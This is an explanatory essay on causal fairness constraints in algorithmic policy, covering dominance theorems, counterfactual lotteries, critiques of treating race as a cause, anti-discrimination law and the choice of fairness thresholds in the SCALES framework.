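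A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is an alternative within the same budget that every stakeholder prefers. The stakeholders all have preferences of the form above and differ only in $\lambda$, so they agree on how to rank any two applicants of the same race and on which applicants are worth admitting. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every population that meets certain conditions, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly Pareto dominated.

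### Why fair policies are dominated

The proof is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds, which requires the groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate and, separately, among those who would not.

1. Only cutoffs can avoid domination. Suppose the college admits someone with a 40% chance of graduating and refuses someone of the same race with a 70% chance. Swapping them adds 0.3 expected graduates and leaves the racial mix unchanged, so every stakeholder prefers the swap. An undominated policy must therefore have a cutoff for each group and admit everyone above it.
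2. Two groups have two cutoffs. The budget ties one to the other, which leaves a single number to choose.
3. Equal rates among applicants who would graduate settle that number. The college then has nothing left to adjust, so the rates among applicants who would not graduate will be equal only by coincidence.
4. A coincidence does not survive small changes. If slightly more of the applicants who would not graduate fall above the cutoff in one group, the rates differ again. The set of populations in which everything happens to fit is therefore negligibly small.

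In an invented example, every chance of graduating between 0 and 1 is equally common in group 0. In group 1, low chances are more common, and the frequency falls linearly to zero at a chance of 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the college admits 75% of the people in group 0 who would graduate and 25% of those who would not. To admit 75% of the future graduates in group 1, it needs a cutoff of about 0.33, which also admits 31% of the applicants in that group who would not graduate. Raising the cutoff to 0.37 lowers that 31% to 25%, but also lowers the share of future graduates admitted to 69%. The college can equalize both rates across the groups only by giving up cutoffs, which means rejecting some applicants while admitting others of the same race who are less likely to graduate.

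Counterfactual predictive parity imposes fewer conditions, so an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no undominated policy can in some common cases where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating.

The theorem assumes that applicants' values to the college are spread over a continuous range. Without that assumption, an undominated policy can satisfy the constraints robustly. In the home-care example, where need is either present or absent, policy A visits exactly those in need and satisfies principal fairness among people with the same need. No alternative is better for a stakeholder who cares only about need. If the authority measured need on a fine scale but compared people only within broad bands, the theorem could apply.

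The theorem also does not cover every causal constraint in SCALES. For path-specific fairness, it requires separate comparisons within at least two kinds of applicants. Group fairness of decisions sets only one condition, that race has no total effect on the average decision. The college can meet it by admitting the half of each group with the best chances of graduating. That policy uses cutoffs and fills the budget, and it is not dominated because it is the best possible policy for a stakeholder whose $\lambda$ equals the difference between the two cutoffs.

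### Who counts as a stakeholder

In the theorem, "every stakeholder" means everyone who judges the college by its totals, the number of graduates and the racial mix. This does not include everyone affected. An applicant with a low score, for example, has a 50% chance of admission in the lottery and none under a cutoff, and would sensibly prefer the lottery.

Even people who care about totals can disagree in ways that the theorem excludes. The formula for $u(x)$ fully counts students who would have graduated elsewhere. An applicant with preparation of 2 has an 88% chance of graduating if admitted and an 82% chance if refused, so admission adds 6 percentage points. For an applicant with preparation of 0, it adds 12. A stakeholder who wants this college to produce graduates ranks the better-prepared applicant first, while one who wants more people to graduate from any college ranks the other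 first. The theorem can apply to either kind of stakeholder separately, but if both count, they may not prefer the same alternative.

Someone might also accept that another policy has better results and still think that policy is wrong. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) mentions moral constraints that prohibit certain actions even when they have the best outcomes. If applicants have a right that race should not influence their admission in any way, the dominance result shows what the college gives up by respecting that right, but it does not show that the college should violate it.

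This defence works better for some constraints than for others. A right not to be refused because of one's race is familiar, but it is less clear that anyone has a right to a procedure that also ignores their preparation. Applicants who worked for their scores might say that a lottery wrongs them. The defence is also weaker if the people the right protects would rather have more places than an exact guarantee.

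### Why exact counterfactual fairness can require a lottery

The proof of the lottery result rests on a fact about averages. Let $d(g,t)$ be the chance of admission for an applicant in group $g$ with score $t$. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance that applicants with the same record would have had in the other group, $g'$:

$$d(g,t) = \sum_{t'} d(g',t')\, P(\text{score would have been } t' \mid g,t)$$

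Suppose that scores are either high or low and that the best chance of admission, 90%, goes to high scorers in group 1. In group 0, 70% of these people would have scored high and 30% low. Fairness then requires

$$0.9 = 0.7\, d(0,\text{high}) + 0.3\, d(0,\text{low})$$

Neither chance on the right can exceed 0.9, so both must equal 0.9. Everyone in group 0 therefore has a 90% chance. Low scorers in group 1 must have the average of the chances they would have had in group 0, which is also 90%. The whole population is therefore in one lottery, and the budget determines the odds. The same argument applies to many possible scores, provided that somebody with any given score might have had any other score in the other group. The home-care lottery arose in a similar way.

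If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, the result would be even stranger, because a fair policy could admit people based on age but still not on test scores.

Nilforoshan and colleagues state the theorem for path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. Their proof changes the applicant's race wherever the decision rule uses it. But when only the path through opportunities and test scores is barred, their worked definition keeps the applicant's actual race in the decision rule and changes only the score. Under that definition, the argument implies that the policy must be a lottery within each group, with odds that may differ between the two groups.

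Other definitions avoid the lottery, such as the one in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), which limits the average effect along barred paths instead of requiring equality for each record. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that their lottery theorem does not apply to such variants, but they expect the resulting policies will usually be dominated.

### When the counterfactual score is certain

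The lottery also depends on uncertainty about what each applicant's score would have been in the other group. In the simulation, moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 raises both opportunities and preparation by 1, so the score rises by $9 + E + M$. The college sees neither $E$ nor $M$, and two applicants with the same record can have very different counterfactual scores.

All of that uncertainty comes from the product $EM$ in the equation for the test score. Without that term, the score would rise by exactly 8 points for everybody. A college that set the cutoff for group 1 at 50 and the cutoff for group 0 at 58 would then be counterfactually fair, because changing an applicant's race would move the score and the cutoff by the same amount. It would admit half of each group. This policy would also be the best one for a stakeholder with a $\lambda$ of about 0.2, so it would not be dominated.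 (The dominance theorem excludes the case, since it requires that an applicant's value in one group should not determine their value in the other.)

Nilforoshan and colleagues mention an exception where race shifts test scores by a constant amount, but they expect it to be rare because race probably affects scores in complex ways that differ between people.

Recent methods for counterfactually fair reinforcement learning assume that a person's counterfactual state can be known with certainty. Zhang and colleagues assume a single background factor for each part of a person's state, so the person's record is enough to identify the factor and, from it, the counterfactual state. This certainty allows their method, like the earlier one based on additive factors, to produce policies that respond to people's condition. If several background factors combine, as they do in the college simulation,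 the assumption is false, and a policy that looks fair under the method may not be.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, give an example in which a small change in one correlation changes which policies are counterfactually fair. A grade equals ability, plus or minus a bias that depends on group, plus random noise. Each person has one noise term for the grade they would get in group 0 and another for group 1, and the correlation between the two is $\sigma$. A natural policy removes the bias from the grade and admits everyone whose corrected grade is above average. This policy is counterfactually fair if $\sigma = 1$, but for any smaller $\sigma$ only a lottery is counterfactually fair. Nobody receives both grades, so $\sigma$ cannot be determined from data.

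The jump is less dramatic if the constraint allows some tolerance. When ability and noise vary equally, as in the example, changing people's group would change the natural policy's decision for a third of them at $\sigma = 0$, but for only about 3% at $\sigma = 0.99$. A 5% limit on that share would permit the policy in the second case. The limit would have to apply to the population as a whole, because an applicant exactly at the cutoff still has a one-half chance of a different decision.

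### Changing the objective instead

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting preferences about diversity into the objective and then choosing the policy with the best expected results. Sharad Goel, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote two papers that develop this position. In *Learning to be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2022) ask stakeholders for their preferences over outcomes, such as lending to people who will repay while keeping lending rates similar across neighbourhoods, and then search for the policy that best satisfies them. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) repeat the finding that causal constraints typically lead to dominated policies.

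Jørgensen and colleagues accept that constraints on policies can have perverse effects, and give their own example. A college wants to admit people from one group, regardless of ability. Both groups have the same average ability, but ability varies less in the favoured group. If a regulator imposes equalized odds, which here means that people of the same ability must have the same chance of admission, the college's best response is to admit everyone of middling ability and refuse both the weakest and the strongest applicants. This policy satisfies the constraint but still benefits the favoured group, which is more common in the middle.

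Their remedy is to require that the objective itself be fair. The designer first chooses essential features, which would be legitimate to use even if they correlated strongly with the protected attribute. The objective is fair if a decision-maker who knew these features could gain nothing by also knowing the protected attribute. The paper calls this property "value of information fairness".

Suppose an employer wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and on their hours. Employees who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer would gain by predicting who will take leave, even if it already knew the quality of everyone's work. The objective is therefore unfair if quality is the only essential feature. Yet a policy that uses an applicant's age and gender to guess whether they will take leave is counterfactually fair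 with respect to leave, because future leave has no causal effect on a job application. The proposed correction measures an employee's hours relative to the average for people who take the same leave.

The approach can also be used to choose the weight on diversity, which Nilforoshan and colleagues left as an arbitrary constant. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated a college that admits half of 100,000 applicants. They treated the test score as the essential feature and adjusted the weight until race added no useful information beyond the score.

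| | Original objective | Adjusted objective |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority applicants admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

The adjustment gave 2,057 places to minority applicants, of whom about 19% graduated. About 24% of the applicants they replaced would have graduated, so the total number of graduates fell by 97.

The result depends on the choice of essential feature. If the designers had chosen graduation itself, the original objective would already have counted as fair and nothing would have changed. A test on the COMPAS data used the seriousness of the charge as the essential feature. The average predicted risk for African-American defendants fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while for white defendants it stayed at 0.43. The average squared error rose from 0.205 to 0.215, compared with 0.250 for a constant prediction. Label bias affects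 these error figures too, since they compare predictions with recorded reoffending.

A policy can be unacceptable even when its objective is fair. If an employer hiring for heavy physical work knew only applicants' hair length, and physical strength was the essential feature, the method would recommend hiring based on hair length. Jørgensen and colleagues concede that this seems unfair, but doubt that any available policy would be better.

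Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference*, keep a fairness measure but change the comparison. Using the college example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, they compare each group's graduation rate under a policy with the rate that group would have if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies satisfy this "no-worse-off" standard perfectly. Under this standard, the college is responsible only for the difference its decisions make, and inequality that exists without the college is the starting point. A college that admitted nobody would also satisfy the standard perfectly, as would a government that refused everyone a subsidy, so the standard would not prevent the refusals in the SCALES study.

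## Choices the formalism does not make

Before a solver can compute a fair policy, someone has to specify what causes what, which causal paths are unfair, whose rewards count and how large a gap is acceptable. SCALES takes all of this as input. Two designers who agree on every fact and use the same solver can therefore get different policies, each satisfying its own designer's constraints.

### Whether a group can be a cause

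Every causal constraint on a protected attribute imagines changing a person's group while something else stays as it was. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this makes no sense for categories such as race and sex. Their argument has four steps:

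1. A causal test of discrimination compares how someone treated a person with how they would have treated that person if only the person's race had been different.
2. The test requires modularity, which means that one part of a causal model can change while every other part works as before.
3. Race is a social category. Where people live, what work they do and what others expect of them are not just effects of race but part of what race is.
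4. Nobody can therefore change race and leave these traits alone, so the test has no clear meaning.

The third step relies on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A stone that breaks a window exists independently of the broken window. The atoms in a water molecule do not cause the molecule in this way, and if we remove one hydrogen atom, what remains is no longer water.

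Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main illustration is religion. Suppose a modeller draws arrows between "Catholic" and various beliefs and practices, such as attending Mass on Sunday. If all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturday instead, modularity would imply that everything else about being Catholic stayed the same. But the meaning of "Catholic" would have changed, and we could not assume that employers would treat Catholics as they do now. A single Catholic who skips Mass, though, does not change what the category means to everyone else.

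The same applies to sex in the Berkeley admissions case. Measuring the direct effect of sex means holding the choice of department fixed. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that part of what sex means in our society is that people see mathematics as "a male-y thing". They doubt that we can judge actual admissions by working out how women would fare in a world where they applied to mathematics as often as men.

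They also argue on moral grounds that the direct effect leaves out the social facts that make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is irrational and unkind, but this is not the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no bearing on a person's position in society. If sex were only a bodily trait, rejecting women would be no different from rejecting people with attached earlobes.

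The objection is stronger for some traits than for others. In the SCALES healthcare example, if gender consists partly of who does paid work and who looks after the family, it is doubtful that we can change gender while holding employment fixed. A broken hip is much harder to see as part of gender. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that many supposed effects of sex are part of sex itself, and they give no way to tell which ones.

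### Replies that keep causal models

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed studying perceptions of a trait instead of the trait itself. The cause is then what a decision-maker believes about somebody, which experimenters can influence. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names to résumés. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more invitations to interview.

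Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about their income or criminal record, for example. If so, a study of the full effect of perceived race should let those beliefs vary. A researcher who holds criminal record fixed is making the moral assumption that people with the same record deserve the same treatment.

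Studying perceptions would help with only some of the constraints in SCALES. A designer can change the group in a program's input and see whether the decision changes, much as the experimenters did with names. But counterfactual fairness also depends on how group membership has affected a person's health over many years, and no single decision-maker's perception explains those effects.

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) treats race as a collection of separable elements. Researchers can measure how people respond to one racial cue, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. A home-care authority could similarly limit the effect of a person's neighbourhood or accent. These effects are easier to define, but someone has to choose the elements, and the constraint covers only the ones they choose.

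Mossé and colleagues put race and its elements in two separate models, one more detailed than the other. They compare this to a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. We can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Both are causal explanations, even though nobody can turn a red object blue without also changing its shade. The simpler model is valid if all shades of red have the same effect on pecking. In general, if the detailed states $x$ and $x'$ belong to the same category, the condition is

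$$P(Y \mid do(x)) = P(Y \mid do(x'))$$

Race could likewise be a summary of ancestry, appearance, name, education and other traits. Changing race would then mean changing some of these traits, and modularity has to hold only within each model. This answers the objection if the condition holds at least approximately, but the condition may fail. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" changes an applicant's likely race, and so does changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university, but Mossé and colleagues note that the two changes may affect interviews differently.

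Suppose changing the name lowers the chance of an interview by 4 percentage points and changing the university lowers it by 1. A threshold on "the effect of race" has to apply to some average of the two. With equal weights, the average is 2.5 points, which exceeds a limit of 2. If the name has a weight of one fifth, the average is 1.6 points and the employer passes.

According to *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025), whether race and gender can serve as summaries of this kind is an open empirical question. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause at all, because studies of race often violate the conditions for inferring causes.

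The relation between race and its elements can change, for instance if so many applicants called Jamal appear in one city that employers come to see the name differently. Mossé and colleagues think small experiments can often ignore such changes, but they contrast these experiments with sweeping changes in policy. A national policy that runs for twenty years might alter what a category means, and equations based on today's data would then no longer be accurate.

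Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the assumption that everything except race must stay the same. One of his examples is a prosecutor who reads an arrest file and decides whether to bring charges. Let $y(z, v)$ be the prosecutor's response to a file with race $z$ and other features $v$. An effect of race is any comparison of the form

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v')$$

The other features may be the same in both files, or they may differ as they typically do between the groups. Suppose the prosecutor charges 80% of people with a long criminal record and 40% of people with a short one, whatever their race, and that 60% of Black arrestees and 30% of white arrestees have long records. If we compare people with the same record, race has no effect. If we give each group its own mix of records, the prosecutor charges 64% of Black arrestees and 52% of white ones, an effect of 12 percentage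 points.

Leavitt counts both figures as causal because each compares how the same decision-maker would respond to different files, which doesn't require imagining a person changing race. The choice between the figures can change a study's conclusion. In his reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were equal.

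For home-care policy A, the two comparisons give 0 and $-0.2$, the same as the direct and total effects. But when a policy is known and each group has its actual mix of needs, the second comparison is the difference between the groups' visit rates, which SCALES can already limit without a causal model. Leavitt's argument also doesn't defend counterfactual fairness, which concerns what would have happened to the same person. It does show that designers can study the effects of race without treating it as an isolated trait, provided they decide which other traits should vary with it.

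### The same path, fair and unfair

A designer who accepts the causal graph still has to divide its paths into fair and unfair ones. At Berkeley, the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but women applied more often to departments with fewer places per applicant. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| | Places | Men applying | Women applying | Admission rate |
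|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 75 | 25 | 60% |
| History | 20 | 25 | 75 | 20% |

Each department admits men and women at the same rate. Overall, 50% of men and 30% of women get in, and the 20-percentage-point difference comes entirely from their choice of department.

Anna and Ben agree on every arrow in the graph and every number in the table, but they disagree about whether this path is fair. Anna thinks it is fair because the applicants decided where to apply, and a department cannot admit people who did not apply to it. Ben thinks it is unfair because schools and families steer girls away from mathematics, and because the university decides how many places each department has.

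For Anna, the effect along unfair paths is zero and the university has nothing to correct. For Ben, it is $-0.2$. To satisfy him, the university could move 20 places from mathematics to history, so that both departments admit 40% of applicants. This closes the gap without considering anybody's sex. The university could also favour women within each department, but that would create a direct effect. A path-specific constraint either includes or excludes a path, so someone who thinks the choice of department is partly free and partly the result of pressure would need a model with separate variables for the two influences.

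Institutions sometimes publish their classification. Leavitt cites a 2002 US Institute of Medicine report that sets out which racial differences in the quality of care count as disparities. The report excludes differences that reflect patients' clinical needs or preferences. Researchers have applied this standard by holding health fixed while letting income differ between racial groups, so differences in care due to income count as disparities.

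Even this standard leaves some cases open to dispute. Suppose a patient refuses an operation because doctors treated her family badly. Her refusal is a preference, so the standard would allow the difference in care, but someone could reasonably see her refusal as a result of the discrimination the standard is meant to detect.

### Direct and total effects in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people worse because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a rule that doesn't mention the attribute but disadvantages one group more than another. Disparate treatment resembles the direct effect and disparate impact resembles the total effect, but neither matches exactly.

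Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, forbids making race or sex a "motivating factor" in an employment decision, even if other factors also played a part. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that Pearl's direct effect captures this only partly, at best. Suppose an employer rejects a Black applicant because of both her race and a missing certificate, and either reason would have been enough. Changing only her race would not change the decision, so the direct effect is zero even though race was a motivating factor.

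Courts also have to decide what to hold fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which Mossé and colleagues discuss, the Supreme Court considered whether an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates by sex. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, and the dissenting justices with a woman attracted to women.

| Employee | Attracted to | Fired? |
|---|---|---|
| Man (the actual case) | Men | Yes |
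| Woman (the majority's comparison) | Men | No |
| Woman (the dissenters' comparison) | Women | Yes |

The majority found sex discrimination because changing the employee's sex changed the outcome. The dissenters changed his sex but held his sexual orientation fixed, and the outcome stayed the same. The case is an example of the modularity problem because nobody can change his sex while holding fixed both his orientation and the sex of the people he is attracted to. His orientation consists of the relation between his sex and theirs.

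A claim of disparate impact treats the employer's practice as the cause, while the total effect treats the person's group as the cause. In the earlier example of religion and place, religion had no total effect on visits under the policy that ignored it, yet 80% of one group and 50% of the other received visits. If these were hiring rates, the gap could support a claim of disparate impact.

Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A constraint on the total effect has no exception for justified disparities. A path-specific constraint that counts the path through job-related qualifications as fair would match the law more closely, although it would still treat group membership as the cause.

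Limiting the total effect can lead to disparate treatment. Home-care policy B meets such a limit by treating similar people differently according to their group, and an employer who did the same would risk a legal claim.

In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order left Title VII's disparate-impact provision in place, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

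Kohler-Hausmann argues that the usual causal account of the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact fails. On that account, race alone causes disparate treatment, while something merely correlated with race causes disparate impact. If some of those correlated things are part of what race is, the account cannot separate the two. She accepts that the law can distinguish between kinds of discrimination on other grounds, but those grounds would need a moral defense.

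### Whose welfare counts, and how to measure it

SCALES does not specify who the stakeholders are. Nashed and colleagues found that most formal definitions of fairness represent only the people a system makes decisions about. They rarely include others, such as a business owner trying to hire someone or the dependents of a prisoner being considered for parole.

Adding one person to the welfare sum can change the best policy. Suppose an authority can make only one home visit, and two people need care. The visit is worth 5 to the first and 4 to the second. The second person's daughter looks after her without pay, and the visit would give the daughter time off worth 3. If welfare is the sum over the two people in need, the authority visits the first. If the sum also includes the daughter, visiting the second person is worth 7, so the authority visits the second person instead.

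The modeler also chooses which actions are available. Nashed and colleagues describe a power company whose model allows only a high price or a low one. The company may charge customers more than necessary because the model omits the normal price, which would have been best. Similarly, if the model divides a city into too few districts, the company may cut off more homes than it has to.

The measure of benefit or need can hide unfairness too. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) note that it is important to distinguish healthcare needs from healthcare costs, in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but one spends a third less on care because its members live far from clinics. A program that measures need by past spending will treat that group as healthier. It can give everyone with the same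 recorded need the same chance of a visit and still visit sick people in that group less often than equally sick people in the other.

### Unfairness that belongs to a place

Tang and colleagues think the choice of protected attributes is too narrow. They want researchers to measure structural injustice, in which social practices, institutions or environments reinforce earlier injustices. It can persist even after everyone stops discriminating. They measure it through social determinants, conditions that people share because of where they live or which institutions they use, such as the funding of local schools. A postcode is only a stand-in for these conditions, which a government can improve, for example by making an area's schools better.

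Tang and colleagues list many papers on causal fairness whose graphs include no variable for where people live, among them those by Kusner, Wu, Nabi and Nilforoshan and their colleagues. They use college admissions to show why this matters. In their model, academic preparation depends on whether an applicant comes from a rich or a poor region, but within a region it does not depend on race. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region.

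These numbers are invented but follow those assumptions. A college has 380 places and first admits everyone with a high score, which means half of the applicants from the rich region and a tenth of those from the poor one. This admits 30% of minority applicants and 40% of majority applicants. The college then equalises the rates at 38% by taking 16 places from randomly chosen majority applicants and offering them to minority applicants with middling scores, which are three times as common in the rich region as in the poor one.

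| | Applicants | Admitted by score | Admitted with equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, poor region | 100 | 10 | 14 |
| Majority, poor region | 200 | 20 | 19 |
| Minority, rich region | 100 | 50 | 62 |
| Majority, rich region | 600 | 300 | 285 |

The gap between racial groups is now zero, but 12 of the 16 places went to applicants from the rich region. The admission rate in the poor region rose only from 10% to 11%, while the rate in the rich region is almost 50%. Majority applicants from the poor region, who went to the same schools as their minority neighbours, have a slightly lower chance of admission than before. Tang and colleagues conclude that measures based only on protected attributes can add new structural injustice.

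SCALES could include region in the state and also limit the gap between regions. The effects that people and places have on each other are harder to represent. If a policy raises the incomes of many people in a poor neighbourhood, the neighbourhood becomes less poor, which also affects residents whom the policy did not help. A model that follows each person separately misses this effect. Including it would require a state that describes the whole neighbourhood, which would make the problem much larger.

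### Who sets the threshold

The threshold may be the hardest input to justify, though it is the simplest to write down. Balakrishnan and colleagues set the limit on disparity at 4 in their ten-step healthcare simulation, but the framework also allows 2 or 8.

Public bodies have sometimes set such numbers. In 1978, American enforcement agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. This rule limits a ratio, whereas the constraints in SCALES limit a difference. Under a limit of 5 percentage points, selection rates of 90% and 80% would violate the constraint but satisfy the four-fifths rule, while rates of 5% and 3% would do the opposite.

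A model can at least show how a threshold affects people in need. Suppose the home-care authority serves 10,000 people and has visits for half of them. To narrow policy A's gap of 20 percentage points in visit rates without adding visits, the authority has to move visits from people in group 0 who need them to people in group 1 who do not. Narrowing the gap by one point takes visits away from 25 people in need. A limit of 5 points instead of 10 therefore leaves another 125 people without the care they need, and about half of them would go to hospital. An elected council could debate these figures, but not if a contractor sets the limit while writing the program.

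### Making the choices visible

The best defence of formal models is that they force people to state such choices. Mossé and colleagues defend their own framework this way, arguing that once researchers have written down which traits make up race, others can challenge the list on moral or factual grounds. Even Hu and Kohler-Hausmann agree that researchers should state their theories openly. They propose another kind of diagram, which would show the social facts that make up a category instead of the effects it supposedly causes.

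In their later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann warn that technical notation makes assumptions hard for outsiders to understand or criticise, and lets moral judgements pass for objective science. In SCALES, for example, a reader can find the misplaced absolute values in the measures of disparity because the formulas are printed, but an official who relies on a verbal description would probably miss them.

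Formal causal analysis reaches public institutions, especially courts. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann describe opposing experts in discrimination cases, including the one that ended affirmative action at Harvard. Kohler-Hausmann recounts a case in which the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Hispanic drivers. An expert had two observers watch the roads and judge which drivers looked Hispanic. The judge excluded this evidence, partly because the expert had given no standard for identifying Hispanic drivers, and ruled against the government in 2015. The court had to settle who counted as Hispanic before anyone could argue about the effect of ethnicity.

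In these cases, experts argued about decisions that somebody had already made. SCALES is meant to help policymakers before they act, but there is little direct evidence on whether a formal model does so. Its case studies tested policies, not how officials would use the framework. The closest evidence is the speed-rule experiment by Svegliato and colleagues, but its participants were technical experts, and the researchers had already chosen the rule. A more relevant test would give officials a real allocation problem, with and without the model, and record whether seeing the consequences changed the principles or thresholds they chose.
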